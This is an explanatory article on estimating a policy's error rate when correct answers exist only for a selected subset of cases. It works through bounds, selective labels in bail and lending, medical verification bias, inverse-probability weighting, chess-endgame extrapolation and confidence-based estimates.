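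A model that predicted the missing clicks overestimated the policies' click rates. With L = 1, the smoothness range was 91.5% narrower than the worst-case range at the cut-off of 0.4 and 73.5% narrower at 0.25. The smoothness range was least helpful for the policy that departed furthest from the records, as it should be. At larger values of L, it consistently overlapped the 95% confidence interval from the random data. At a cut-off of 0.3, the researchers could guarantee a click rate of at least 4.5% if L was at most 0.5.

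### Why the known region can't supply the slope

The error rate's steepest slope in the known region gives a minimum for L, which was enough to rule out L = 1 in the yeast test. It gives no maximum, because the error rate can rise faster outside that region. Khan and colleagues conclude that choosing a value above the minimum requires a subjective judgement about the problem.

Extrapolating from the measured slope can greatly underestimate the error rate, as it did for Leela's strong network. In tests by Haque and colleagues, the network's error rate without search rose by 0.22 percentage points from three pieces to four. A grader with only the three- and four-piece tables, who took 0.22 points per piece as the steepest possible slope, would have concluded that the rate with five pieces was at most 0.45%. In the five-piece ending they tested, it was 1.86%. That ending may be harder than most,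 but the grader could not have predicted its error rate from the three- and four-piece results.

The assumption also depends on how the grader measures distance. Chess positions that differ by one pawn step can have different results and different correct moves, so an error rate that appears to change smoothly with the number of pieces may change abruptly with their positions. Khan and colleagues add that when states have very many features, most states are far apart, so even a correct L gives loose bounds.

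### Comparing two policies

Often a grader only needs to know which of two policies is better, and that can be much easier. Suppose both policies face the same states. (Policies whose actions lead them to different states need further care.) Wherever they choose the same action, they are both right or both wrong, so that state adds equally to both error rates and cancels in the difference. Only ungraded states where they act differently leave any doubt. If these make up a share D of all decisions, then

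E_B − E_A lies within D of q·(e_K for B − e_K for A)

Suppose again that q = 0.2, and that policy A errs on 1% of graded decisions and policy B on 4%. A's overall error rate is then between 0.2% and 80.2%, and B's is between 0.8% and 80.8%. These ranges are almost identical, so we can't rank the policies from them alone, but we may be able to by comparing the policies' decisions directly. B's extra errors in graded states add 0.2 × 3% = 0.6 points to its overall error rate. If the policies act differently in ungraded states on only 0.5% of all decisions, B's error rate is between 0.1 and 1.1 points higher than A's, so A is certainly better, although both could still be wrong most of the time.

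If the two policies differ in ungraded states that make up 2% of all decisions, the difference between their scores lies between −1.4 and +2.6 points, so either policy could be better. The grader could settle the comparison by finding the correct answers for only that 2%, one-fortieth of the ungraded region.

The separate ranges are misleading because they allow the same action in the same ungraded state to count as right for one policy and wrong for the other. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, avoid this by filling in the missing answers the same way for both policies. Their examples include bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would commit an offence before trial only if a judge releases them. To test an existing algorithm, they fill in each missing outcome so that the algorithm's decision is correct.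 No other way of filling them in favors the existing algorithm more. If one of those outcomes were reversed, the existing algorithm would gain an error, while a rival would gain one only if it had made the same decision. So a rival that performs better in this test would perform better however the missing outcomes were filled in.

Liu and colleagues prove that whenever this test rules out the existing algorithm, they can construct a single alternative that makes fewer errors in each of two demographic groups, whatever the missing outcomes are. The alternative also doesn't widen the gap in how often the two groups receive a given decision. The result covers yes-or-no outcomes and requires some observed outcomes of both kinds in essentially every type of case. They have not yet applied it to real data.

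### How many labels a choice needs

In *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?*, Kuboyama (2026) measured how much grading it takes to identify the most accurate classifier with certainty. The study made 108 comparisons of four or eight classifiers each, using nine datasets. A *certificate* is a set of labels (correct answers) that determines the winner whatever the remaining labels are. On average, at least two classifiers disagreed on 21% of a dataset's test examples. In all 108 comparisons, the labels for those examples formed a certificate.

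They settled none of the 108 when Kuboyama also scored the classifiers on their confidence. Under this measure, a classifier accepts its most confident predictions first, and earlier errors count for more. Suppose two classifiers make the same predictions on two examples, but one is more confident about the first example and the other about the second. If only the first prediction is wrong, the classifier that was more confident in it gets the worse score. The shared error no longer cancels, because it affects the two scores by different amounts. A grader who weights errors by the harm they do will meet the same problem whenever the same mistake does more harm under one policy than under another.

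With this measure, the smallest certificates contained 56–57% of the labels on average. Kuboyama could also calculate a minimum size from the predictions and confidence rankings before reading any labels. This minimum showed that 20% of the labels would be too few in 96 of the 108 comparisons. Finding a certificate requires reading more labels than it contains, because nobody knows in advance which ones will matter. The best search method read about 80% of the labels.

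Judging the classifiers under shared answers also reduced the number of labels a grader had to read here. On six of the datasets, a grader who computed a separate range for each classifier had to read 99.4% of the labels before one classifier clearly won. A grader who read the labels in the same order but directly bounded the difference between the classifiers had to read 85.2%.

Kuboyama also compared ways of scoring confidence for ten pretrained image classifiers, each with 10,000 test images. Identifying the best one took 68–91% of the labels. Accepting any within 0.0005 of the best score reduced this to 50–67%. All these guarantees concern the best choice on a fixed set of examples, so they don't extend to new examples.

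### Rare, severe errors

A policy with a low average loss can still make a few disastrous decisions, so graders may care more about the worst cases. *Conditional value-at-risk*, a measure from finance, is the average loss over the worst share β of cases, such as the worst 5%. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) derives the tightest bounds on this measure when past decisions determine which outcomes are observed.

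Missing answers create more uncertainty about the average loss over the worst decisions than about the average over all decisions. If losses run from 0 to 1, coverage is 99% and every graded decision has zero loss, the average over all decisions is at most 0.01. But the ungraded 1% could make up a fifth of the worst 5% of decisions, so the average loss over that 5% could be as high as 0.2. Over the worst 1%, it could be 1. When every graded loss is zero, the upper bound for the worst fraction β of decisions is the ungraded share divided by β, up to the maximum loss. Once the ungraded share is at least β, ungraded decisions could make up that whole fraction, so the grades can't rule out an average equal to the maximum loss.

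The ranking of two predictors can also reverse depending on the hidden outcomes. In Mansouri's example, a grader sees the outcomes of 25% of cases, half of them 0 and half 1. One predictor always predicts 0 and the other always predicts 1, so each is wrong on half of the graded cases. If all the hidden outcomes are 0, the average loss over the worst half of all cases is 0.25 for the first predictor and 1 for the second. If the hidden outcomes are all 1, the two losses are swapped.

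To get useful bounds, Mansouri limits how much hidden outcomes can differ from observed ones. A number Γ caps the ratio between the odds of an outcome in hidden cases and its odds in observed cases with the same characteristics. Γ = 1 means the odds are equal. With Γ = 2, an outcome that has a 50% probability in observed cases can have a probability anywhere from 33% to 67% in hidden cases. As with the slope L, the value of Γ has to come from outside the graded data.

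Simulations with Γ = 2 used the squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome as the loss, averaged over the worst quarter of cases. As the sample grew from 1,000 to 100,000, the width of the guaranteed range fell from 0.614 to 0.147. Lack of identification due to the hidden outcomes contributed 0.095 to the width at every sample size, and sampling error contributed the rest.

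Mansouri also took loans with known repayment outcomes and hid about 55% of the outcomes in 20 different ways, with hidden and observed cases differing by up to Γ = 3. This gave 60 comparisons between pairs of models on the worst 5% of cases. Bounds that allowed for Γ = 3 correctly identified the better model in 37 and left 23 undecided. Assuming no difference between hidden and observed cases gave a winner in all 120 comparisons across two tail levels, but 16 of those winners were wrong.

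To choose which hidden outcomes to recover, Mansouri ranks cases by how uncertain the outcome is and by how much it would change the loss above a chosen severe level. In the loan data, recovering about 16% of the hidden outcomes in this order removed a median of 61% of the estimated uncertainty about losses above that level, compared with 16% for outcomes picked at random. Picking the cases whose predictions are closest to 50% can waste effort, because a prediction of 50% has the same squared error whether or not the borrower repays.

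For the same reason, a forecaster that always predicts 50% has a loss of exactly 0.25 in every case, so its tail loss is known even when outcomes are hidden. Its loss in the worst 5% of cases is far below that of the models Mansouri fitted, which is about 0.85, but its average loss is nearly twice theirs.

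## Why states with known answers are not a fair sample

Few graders report a range as wide as the worst case allows. Most report the error rate in the known region as if it held everywhere. Since E = q·e_K + (1 − q)·e_U, this figure misses the true error rate by

e_K − E = (1 − q)·(e_K − e_U)

The grade differs from the policy's overall error rate because of *selection bias*, the error that arises when graded states differ from ungraded ones. At 1% coverage, the grade is off by 99% of the difference between the error rates in the two regions. That difference can be large. KataGo erred on about one in sixty positions in one problem set and one in four in another.

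States with known answers differ from the rest because answers don't become known at random. Programmers solve small games before large ones. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Experts label the cases they agree on and set the others aside. Test writers keep the questions they can mark, so mathematics tests favour problems with a checkable final answer. Reviewers for *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of very hard questions for language models, had instructions to look for an "objectively correct, univocal answer" and to exclude ethics and matters of personal interpretation.

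In each of these examples, the graded states are probably easier than the rest, so the policy looks better than it is. But selection can also make a policy look worse.

### Questions that models had already failed

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, built a test of 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They put each candidate question to five models, four times each, and kept it only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. A question that every model fails 1% of the time has an 18% chance of being kept, while one that every model fails 10% of the time has an 88% chance, so this rule keeps the harder question almost five times as often.

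The researchers wrote variants of each question and kept only those that at least one model also got wrong. Four people tried each original question, and the researchers dropped it if fewer than three got it right. After an audit, they removed 115 of the remaining 251 families of questions for faults such as ambiguity or a wrong reference answer. Finally, they cut one variant from each family, choosing the one the audit had flagged or, if it had flagged none, the one that models passed most often.

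The best five models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 86% when success required answering four variants of a question correctly four times each. Kelly and colleagues note that the test is not a uniform sample of everyday queries. The 2–4% error rate is presumably higher than it would be across all questions that people find this easy, but estimating how much higher would require results on the questions the researchers threw out. The error rate also depends on the mix of questions. Misread images caused about 73% of the wrong answers, and the share of questions that include an image, 58%, isn't based on how often people send images to a model.

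The bias is probably smaller for new models than for the models used to filter the questions. A question that an older model failed by chance is no harder than others for newer models, and 16 of the 18 models in the results came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions.

People and models had trouble with different kinds of questions, so choosing questions that people find easy may not offset choosing questions that models fail. Across 19 categories of candidate questions, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64. Models were no better on questions that all four people solved (89% correct) than on those that three of them solved (93%). Every candidate was meant to make models fail, which could distort the correlation. Still, a grader who keeps only the states that people find clear can't assume that those states are easy for the policy.

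### Bail and the most lenient judge

A judge who sets bail decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses the term *selective labels* for data like the records of these decisions, where past choices determine which outcomes exist. Only released defendants have the chance to miss a hearing. If an algorithm would have detained someone the judge released, we can check the records to see whether that would have prevented a missed hearing, but if it would have released someone the judge detained, we can't tell whether that person would have returned to court.

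D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the same asymmetry at a company that made very small loans. The company could use repayment records to test an AI system where it was stricter than the loan officers, but not where it was more generous. Yet it needed to know how lending to more people would affect its losses.

A grader could guess the missing outcomes from released defendants with similar records. But judges also see things that nobody writes down, such as how a defendant behaves in court. If those things influenced the decision, the detained defendants may be riskier than released ones who look the same on paper. Lakkaraju and colleagues avoid this guess with a method they call *contraction*, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others:

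1. Take judges who receive cases at random from the same pool, and find the one who releases the largest share.
2. Take the defendants this judge released. All their outcomes are known.
3. Rank them by the algorithm's predicted risk. Starting with the riskiest, count them as detained until the share still free matches the share a stricter judge releases.
4. Divide the number of missed hearings among those still free by the number of defendants the lenient judge saw.
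5. Compare this failure rate with the stricter judge's, calculated in the same way.

Suppose the lenient judge released 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of them missed their hearing. A stricter judge released 70 of 100, and 10 missed theirs. The algorithm would detain the 20 it rates riskiest of the first judge's 90, and 12 of these missed their hearing. That leaves 70 released and 6 missed hearings, so the algorithm's failure rate is 6% of all defendants and the stricter judge's is 10%. The comparison is fair because random assignment makes the two caseloads alike on average, even in ways nobody recorded.

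Contraction can't test an algorithm that would release more than 90 of the 100. It also keeps the lenient judge's ten detentions, so it tests the algorithm and that judge together. If the algorithm alone would have released four of those ten and detained four others, its true failure rate could be up to four points higher or lower. The comparison is also invalid if a court sends its most serious cases to particular judges. The estimate comes from one judge's caseload, which may be small, and the method handles only yes-or-no outcomes.

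D'Amour explains how a later method, by Ben-Michael and colleagues, can get more from two groups of decision-makers than from the most lenient one alone. Suppose a lender assigns applicants at random to two groups of loan officers, and an AI system would lend to 60% of applicants. The table shows what happens to the applicants the AI would accept, as shares of all applicants:

| Loan officers | Lent to and repaid | Lent to and defaulted | Outcome unknown |
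|---|---|---|---|
| Careful group | 30% | 2% | 28% |
| Permissive group | 28% | 10% | 22% |

The careful group shows that at least 30% of all applicants would both pass the AI's test and repay. The permissive group shows that at least 10% would pass it and default. No applicant can both repay and default, so the two figures add up to 40%, and the unknown share falls to 20%. This gain is possible only because the careful group found more of the good borrowers. If one decision-maker is the most lenient with every type of applicant, the others add nothing. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) shows that, in that case, the most lenient one gives the tightest lower bound.

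### When a test decides who gets checked

Medical researchers had met the same problem decades earlier. The definitive test for a disease is often invasive, so doctors tend to offer it only after a positive result on a less invasive test. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men with a high level of prostate-specific antigen in their blood, so there is little information about how many other men have cancer. A study that grades the blood test on biopsied men alone will have *verification bias*.

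Suppose 1,000 men take the blood test. All 200 with a positive result have a biopsy, which finds 100 cancers. Of the 800 with a negative result, 80 have a biopsy, which finds 8 cancers. Among the biopsied men, the blood test was positive for 100 of the 108 with cancer, a *sensitivity* of 93%, and negative for 72 of the 172 without it, a *specificity* of 42%. As *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains, checking mainly the positives makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low.

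A correction that Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published in 1983 assumes that, among men with the same blood result, cancer is as common in those without a biopsy as in those with one. Here 10% of the biopsied men who tested negative had cancer, so the corrected estimate is 80 cancers among all 800 men who tested negative. Sensitivity falls to 100 out of 180, or 56%, and specificity rises to 720 out of 820, or 88%.

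Each of the eight cancers among the negatives now counts ten times, so the result is sensitive to chance. If the biopsies had found four, the corrected sensitivity would have been 71%. For this reason, such corrections were inadequate in the prostate paper's simulations when there were few false negatives. The correction will also be wrong if doctors chose those 80 men because something else about them was worrying.

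Researchers often overlooked verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review by Greenes and Begg of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, which found it unrecognised in 26% of them.

### Weighting the labels

The Begg and Greenes correction is equivalent to a more general method, *inverse-probability weighting*. Suppose a policy meets 6,000 easy states and 4,000 hard ones. It errs on 2% of the easy states and 20% of the hard ones, for a total of 920 errors, or 9.2%. Half of the easy states have labels, but only 5% of the hard ones do.

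| | States | Labelled | Errors found | Weight | Weighted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 6,000 | 3,000 | 60 | 2 | 120 |
| Hard | 4,000 | 200 | 40 | 20 | 800 |

The policy makes 100 errors in 3,200 labelled states, a raw error rate of 3.1%. The true rate across all states is three times that, because hard states make up 40% of all states but 6% of the labelled ones.

To correct it, let π be the chance that a state has a label, and count each labelled state 1/π times. A state where the policy errs then adds 1/π to the error count with probability π, and nothing otherwise. On average it adds π × 1/π = 1, just as it would if every state had a label. The estimate for N states is

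E ≈ (1/N) × the sum of 1/π over the labelled errors

In the example, this gives 920/10,000, which equals the true rate of 9.2%. With real data, the result would vary by chance but be right on average.

The method requires every kind of state to have some chance of a label, a condition known as *positivity*. It also requires that, among states that look the same in the records, the policy errs as often on the labelled ones as on the unlabelled ones. The second condition is a milder version of the missing-at-random assumption because it compares only states that look alike, so easy and hard states can have very different chances of a label.

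Now suppose none of the hard states has a label, so weighting can't correct for them. The remaining labels give an error rate of 2%. The grader knows only that the easy states contribute 1.2 percentage points to E, so the worst-case range for E is 1.2% to 41.2%.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that we should expect data with selective labels to lack outcomes for some kinds of cases, because experts who are sure of a case never make the decision that would reveal its outcome. For instance, defendants arrested for murder in New Hampshire may be ineligible for release, so court data there may contain no outcomes for them, however many years it covers.

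A very small chance of being labeled is almost as bad as no chance. If 0.5% of the hard states were labeled, there would be 20 labeled states, each with a weight of 200. The policy would be expected to err on four of them, and if it erred on three instead, the estimate would drop from 9.2% to 7.2%. Chang and Wiens (2024) point out in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* that chances near 0 or 1 are likely when doctors order tests by a strict rule, since a patient either has the required symptoms or doesn't.

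Suppose again that 200 hard states are labelled, but that they are easier than the other hard states and the policy errs on only 10% of them. The weighted count is 120 + 20 × 20 = 520 errors, so the estimate is 5.2%. The true rate is still 9.2%, because the policy errs on 20.5% of the unlabelled hard states. A grader who can tell only easy states from hard ones would not notice that the estimate is too low, and extra labels chosen in the same way would only make it look more certain.

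If something in the labelled data explains why those states are easier, the grader can correct for the bias or at least bound it. Suppose 2,800 of the hard states are routine, with an error rate of 5%, and 1,200 are tricky, with an error rate of 55%. Graders labelled 180 routine ones and 20 tricky ones, which gives the 10% above. If they knew how many of all the hard states were tricky, they could weight each type separately and recover the true value of E, 9.2%. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (Liu, Wang and Altman, 2026) gives a bound for cases where graders don't know this. It assumes that all the hard states have the error rate of the worst type, here 55%, so E is at most 23.2%, compared with 68.8% under no assumptions. The bound holds only if the labelled data include every factor that affected the selection, and at least some labels for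 every type.

### Heart patients whom nobody tested

*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) found that selection can do more than shift the grades of models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. The models were meant to detect *acute coronary syndrome*, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart muscle. Confirming it requires *catheterisation*, in which doctors thread a tube into the heart's arteries.

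The researchers used a hospital emergency department's records of 2,437 visits that led to catheterisation and 65,854 that led to neither catheterisation nor a stress test. They trained three models on the catheterised patients to predict who would need a stent or bypass surgery within ten days. They measured performance by *AUC*, the chance that a model scores a random patient with the outcome higher than a random patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

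Among catheterised patients, the models' AUCs ranged from 0.740 to 0.770. Nobody had examined the untested patients' arteries, so for them the researchers checked whether the models predicted death or another major cardiovascular event within 30 days. These AUCs ranged from 0.381 to 0.478, which means the patients the models rated as safer had more of these events.

Schubert and colleagues propose an explanation involving cases that don't show on an ECG. Suppose 10% of patients have such a hidden condition, whatever their ECG looks like. Doctors catheterise 90% of patients with an abnormal ECG, whether or not they have the condition. Among patients with a normal ECG, doctors catheterise 80% of those with the condition, who tend to have other worrying signs, and 5% of the rest. As a result, 64% of catheterised patients with a normal ECG have the condition, but only 10% of those with an abnormal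 one do. A model that uses only ECGs and is trained only on catheterised patients will therefore predict a higher risk for patients with a normal ECG. Among patients who were not catheterised, however, 2% of those with a normal ECG have the condition, compared with 10% of those with an abnormal one.

To test this, they trained separate models for different diagnoses, using 14,367 ECGs from patients in Chongqing, all of whom had had their arteries examined. They then applied the models to the untested patients in the first hospital. Models trained on three types of heart attack had AUCs of 0.680 to 0.709. A model trained on unstable angina, which often leaves no trace on an ECG, had an AUC of 0.310. Major events occurred in 34.3% of the tenth of patients it scored lowest and in 5.7% of the tenth it scored highest.

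These results fit the explanation but don't rule out others. The outcome was surgery or a stent in the tested patients but major events in the untested ones, and major events can have causes other than a missed coronary syndrome. Even among catheterised patients, the unstable-angina model tended to give lower scores to those who had major events than to those who didn't (AUC 0.402), so the change from tested to untested patients doesn't explain all of its reversal.

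A simulation gave a cleaner test and showed the second failure of weighting. A model trained on simulated tested patients had an AUC of 0.378 among the untested. Weighting the training data by each patient's chance of being tested, estimated from the model's inputs, left the AUC unchanged. Weighting by the true chance, which also depended on clinical signs missing from those inputs, raised it to 0.638. Real hospitals don't record everything that led to a test, so weighting by the true chance is rarely possible.

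### Treating expert agreement as an answer

Another approach is to fill in missing labels from the decisions. Some medical datasets count every untested patient as healthy. Chang and Wiens warn that this builds in doctors' biases, since women, for example, get too few tests for cardiovascular disease. A policy that correctly flags an untested woman as ill would be marked wrong.

De-Arteaga and colleagues proposed a more careful version in 2018. They first train a model to predict the expert's decision. If the predicted probability of the decision that would reveal the outcome is below a threshold, such as 5%, they assume the experts agree and use the experts' judgement as the label. Other unlabelled cases stay unlabelled, and weighting can correct for the remaining selection. The expert labels cover the cases that weighting can't, which are those where experts always decide the same way.

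The researchers tested this method on records from a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, using the first referral for each of 47,305 children. Call workers choose which referrals to investigate, and only those have a record of whether the child went into care within 730 days. Adding labels for calls that workers consistently turned away made almost no difference to overall accuracy, because there were few such calls. The researchers then altered the data so that workers confidently and correctly turned away many more. A model trained only on investigated calls now rated many of the uninvestigated calls as high-risk, but this problem appeared only when the test included the added labels.

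A model can confidently predict an expert's decision even when other experts would disagree, because one expert may have handled all the similar calls. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues therefore check whether each prediction depends on the past decisions of many experts or only a few.

Experts can agree because they share a mistaken belief or a bias, and the observed data alone can't rule this out. In the human trials for *Humanity's First Exam*, three of four people named a real treaty when the question concerned an event that never happened. They weren't experts, but a grader who took their agreement as the answer would have marked a correct model wrong. Grading against expert consensus measures disagreement with the experts, so a policy loses marks wherever it is right and they are wrong, and the grade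 can't show that the policy is better than they are.

### Coma patients and the experts' guesses

Sometimes expert opinion is the only evidence there will ever be. After a cardiac arrest, many patients remain in a coma, and doctors and families must decide whether to continue life support. If they stop, the patient dies and nobody learns whether the patient would have woken up, so a prediction that a patient won't recover can be self-fulfilling.

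*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,497 such patients from one medical centre. The outcome was clear for 1,068 of them, of whom 726 recovered and 342 did not. For the other 1,429, it is unknown whether they would have recovered, because treatment was withdrawn or another event, such as organ failure, intervened. Coverage was therefore only 43%. Three to five experts reviewed each of these 1,429 cases and estimated the patient's chance of regaining consciousness and leaving hospital alive if life support had continued.

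The researchers trained one neural network only on the clear cases and trained another with a strong push towards the experts' estimates for the rest. They graded the probabilities on clear cases by *Brier score*, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, where lower is better.

| Model | AUC, clear cases | Brier score, clear cases | Average distance from experts, unclear cases |
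|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on clear cases only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
| Moderate push towards experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Strong push towards experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

The three models have almost identical AUC, the usual measure, on the clear cases. On the unclear cases, the first model's predicted chances of recovery differ from the experts' average by 41 percentage points, and the third's by 5. A hospital choosing between these two models by their AUC on the clear cases would have no reason to prefer either, though they give families very different forecasts.

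The third model isn't necessarily better. It came close to the experts by giving almost everyone a low chance, including many patients who did recover. Among the clear cases, 68% of patients recovered. Forecasting 68% for every patient would give a Brier score of about 0.218 on those cases, which is better than both the second and the third model. Shen and colleagues present the choice as a trade-off and don't say which model is better.

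They also don't treat the experts' estimates as the truth. If doctors are generally too pessimistic about certain patients, that pessimism could have led some to withdraw treatment and others to rate the patients' chances as low. The first model might then be less wrong about those patients than its 41-point distance suggests, and collecting more records of this kind couldn't show whether it is.

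## Extending an error rate from graded to ungraded states

When a whole kind of state has no labels, weighting can't help, but a grader can look for a pattern in the graded states and assume that it continues. The smoothness bounds gave a range under a similar assumption, while extrapolation gives a single figure. The steps are:

1. Choose a measure of difficulty that the grader can compute for every state, without knowing the correct answer.
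2. Work out the policy's error rate at each level of difficulty in the known region, and fit a curve.
3. Hide the hardest graded states, refit the curve to the others, and compare its prediction with the error rate in the hidden states.
4. If the prediction is good, read off the curve at the difficulty of each ungraded state, and average over visits. This gives an estimate of e_U.

Step 3 has to hide the hardest graded states. Randomly chosen states would be about as difficult as the ones that remain, so the test would show only that the curve fits within the range of the data. Even a curve that predicts the hardest graded states well may fail on the ungraded states, which are often much harder.

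### What predicts a mistake

Anyone choosing a difficulty measure needs to know what makes errors more likely. Anderson and colleagues compared three possible factors in chess: the difficulty of the position, the skill of the player and the time left on the clock. Their data covered 24.6 million moves by amateurs on a free internet server and 880,000 moves by top players in tournaments, all made in positions with six pieces or fewer.

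Their main measure of difficulty is *blunder potential*, the share of legal moves that are mistakes:

β = b/n

Here n is the number of legal moves and b is the number of mistakes among them. If 18 of 20 legal moves throw away a win, β is 0.9, which is also the chance that a random move would be a mistake. A simple curve fits the observed error rates quite well:

error rate = β / (c − (c − 1)·β)

The curve gives the error rate of a player who is c times as likely to choose any given correct move as any given mistake. The best fit for c was about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the top players. At a blunder potential of 0.5, the curve gives error rates of 6% for the amateurs and 1% for the top players. At 0.9, it gives 38% and 8%.

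The researchers then trained a model to tell mistakes from correct moves, using 600,000 amateur moves, half of them mistakes, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The model was right 53% of the time using only the time left on the clock, 55% using only the players' ratings and 73% using only blunder potential. Adding further measures of difficulty, based on the opponent's possible replies, raised this to 75%, and adding ratings and time didn't improve it.

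Skill matters more when difficulty is fixed. The researchers trained a separate model on each of 25 common positions with at least 500 recorded mistakes each, and the player's rating alone predicted mistakes with 62% accuracy on average. But in a few common positions, stronger players erred more often than weaker ones for no apparent strategic reason.

In an ungraded position, a grader can count the legal moves but not the bad ones, because identifying those takes a tablebase. It therefore can't compute blunder potential, the best predictor in this study. The study also found that players who spent longer on a move were more likely to get it wrong, even in the same position. A grader can observe thinking time in any state because it comes from the player rather than the oracle.

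### Counting the pieces

The number of pieces on the board is also known for every position. In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023) tested Leela and Stockfish, another leading open-source engine, on endings with three, four and five pieces. The table pools their counts for winning positions, with both networks playing without search. To predict the five-piece error rate, we multiply the four-piece rate by the ratio of the four-piece rate to the three-piece rate, as a grader without five-piece tablebases might.

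| Network | Three pieces | Four pieces | Five pieces, predicted | Five pieces, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela | 0.49% | 0.93% | 1.76% | 1.66% |
| Stockfish | 0.05% | 1.57% | 52% | 1.40% |

The rule works well for Leela but is absurd for Stockfish, whose error rate fell. Its success with Leela also looks like luck. In tests by Haque and colleagues, which used a different Leela network and different endings, the same rule predicts an error rate of 5.8% with five pieces, three times the actual rate, while adding the increase instead of multiplying gave a figure that was far too low. Two earlier error rates are therefore not enough to determine which rule to use.

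One reason for the failure is that the groups contain different kinds of endgame. The three-piece wins have a queen or rook against a bare king. With four pieces, each side has one piece besides its king, and with five, White has two pieces against a single pawn. The fifth piece therefore often increases White's advantage, which could make the win easier to keep.

In rook against pawn, Stockfish erred in 3.56% of winning positions. Giving White an extra bishop reduced this to 0.92%, and an extra knight to 1.49%. Leela's error rate rose from 1.17% to 1.29% with the bishop and 1.78% with the knight. The extra piece made the task easier for Stockfish and harder for Leela, so the number of pieces doesn't measure difficulty in the same way for both.

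Leela's error rate also varied among endings with five pieces, from 1.04% for queen and knight against pawn to 3.36% for bishop and knight against pawn. If Sadmine and colleagues had tested only bishop and knight against pawn, the prediction of 1.76% would have been about half the true rate.

### Confidence thresholds

A classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) usually reports how confident it is in each answer. Like a player's thinking time, its confidence is available in every state. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, turn it into an estimate of the error rate with a method they call *average thresholded confidence*. If s(x) is the confidence in state x, the grader finds the threshold t for which

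share of graded states with s(x) < t = e_K

and then estimates

e_U ≈ share of ungraded states with s(x) < t

Suppose a policy errs on 10% of graded states, and its confidence is below 0.6 in 10% of them. If its confidence is below 0.6 in 25% of ungraded states, the estimate of e_U, the error rate on ungraded states, is 25%. The confidence figures don't have to be accurate probabilities. If a policy reports 99% confidence when it is right 90% of the time, the estimate can still be good, provided the policy is overconfident to the same degree on graded and ungraded states. The method assumes that the threshold that gives the right error rate on graded states also gives the right one on ungraded states.

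Garg and colleagues tested this on image and text classifiers, using labels from the new data only to check the estimates. For a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the estimates were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points on images that differed from the training data in naturally occurring ways. The average error was 18.3 points on a task called Nonliving-26, where the new images showed types of object that were missing from the training data but belonged to familiar categories. The other methods they compared had errors of 29 to 32 points on this task after the same recalibration.

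Unknown regions often resemble the second test more than the first, because whole kinds of state have no known answers. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) warns that confidence may stop tracking accuracy when the data change. It combines the specialised model with a broadly trained one, which generally gave better estimates than earlier methods. This method no longer assumes that the policy's own confidence remains informative, but it makes a similar assumption about the combination.

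### Why no method works for every shift

Garg and colleagues also proved that these failures are unavoidable. Suppose a grader knows everything about the graded states, including their answers, and everything about the ungraded states except their answers. The grader can work out an arbitrary classifier's error rate in the ungraded states only if the grader's assumptions also determine how the answers there depend on the visible features. Without such assumptions, no method gives the right error rate for every kind of change.

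A small example shows why. A policy diagnoses flu in every patient with a fever. Among 1,000 graded patients, 500 have a fever, and 400 of those have flu. None of the 500 without a fever has flu. The policy therefore errs on 100 patients, or 10%. In a new group with no confirmed diagnoses, 75% have a fever. Two explanations fit:

- Fevers have become more common, but a patient with a fever is as likely to have flu as before. The policy still errs on 20% of patients with a fever, so its error rate is 75% × 20% = 15%.
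- Flu has become more common, but causes fever as often as before. Everyone with flu has a fever, as does one in six of the others. For 75% of the group to have a fever, 70% must have flu. The policy errs on one-sixth of the remaining 30%, so its error rate is 5%.

Statisticians call these *covariate shift* and *label shift*. The grader sees the same data in both cases, but the policy has become worse in one and better in the other. A method that estimates a 15% error rate will be wrong if flu has become more common, and one that estimates 5% will be wrong if only fevers have become more common.

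Changes that the grader can't see cause similar trouble. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tried to predict how well language models would do on altered versions of maths problems. A standard correction for the visible differences gave estimates that were too high, especially when the altered problems required different reasoning rather than only new numbers. The paper therefore also computes worst-case bounds from an assumed strength for the unseen differences. The bound matched the true performance at some assumed strength, but the grader has to choose that strength without the answers, as with the slope L and Mansouri's Γ.

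### Agreement between models

A grader with two models can use their disagreements instead of their confidence. The simplest version trains the same kind of network twice, with different random choices during training, to get two policies f and f′. It then estimates

e_U ≈ share of ungraded states where f(x) ≠ f′(x)

The rate at which two networks disagree is an accurate estimate of their error rate only if they share the right proportion of their mistakes. Suppose each errs on 20% of states, and they always give the same wrong answer when both err. If they err together on 10% of states, each also errs alone on another 10%, so they disagree on 20% and the estimate is exact. If they err together on 15%, they disagree on only 10%, and the estimate is half the true rate. If they make all the same mistakes, the estimate is zero.

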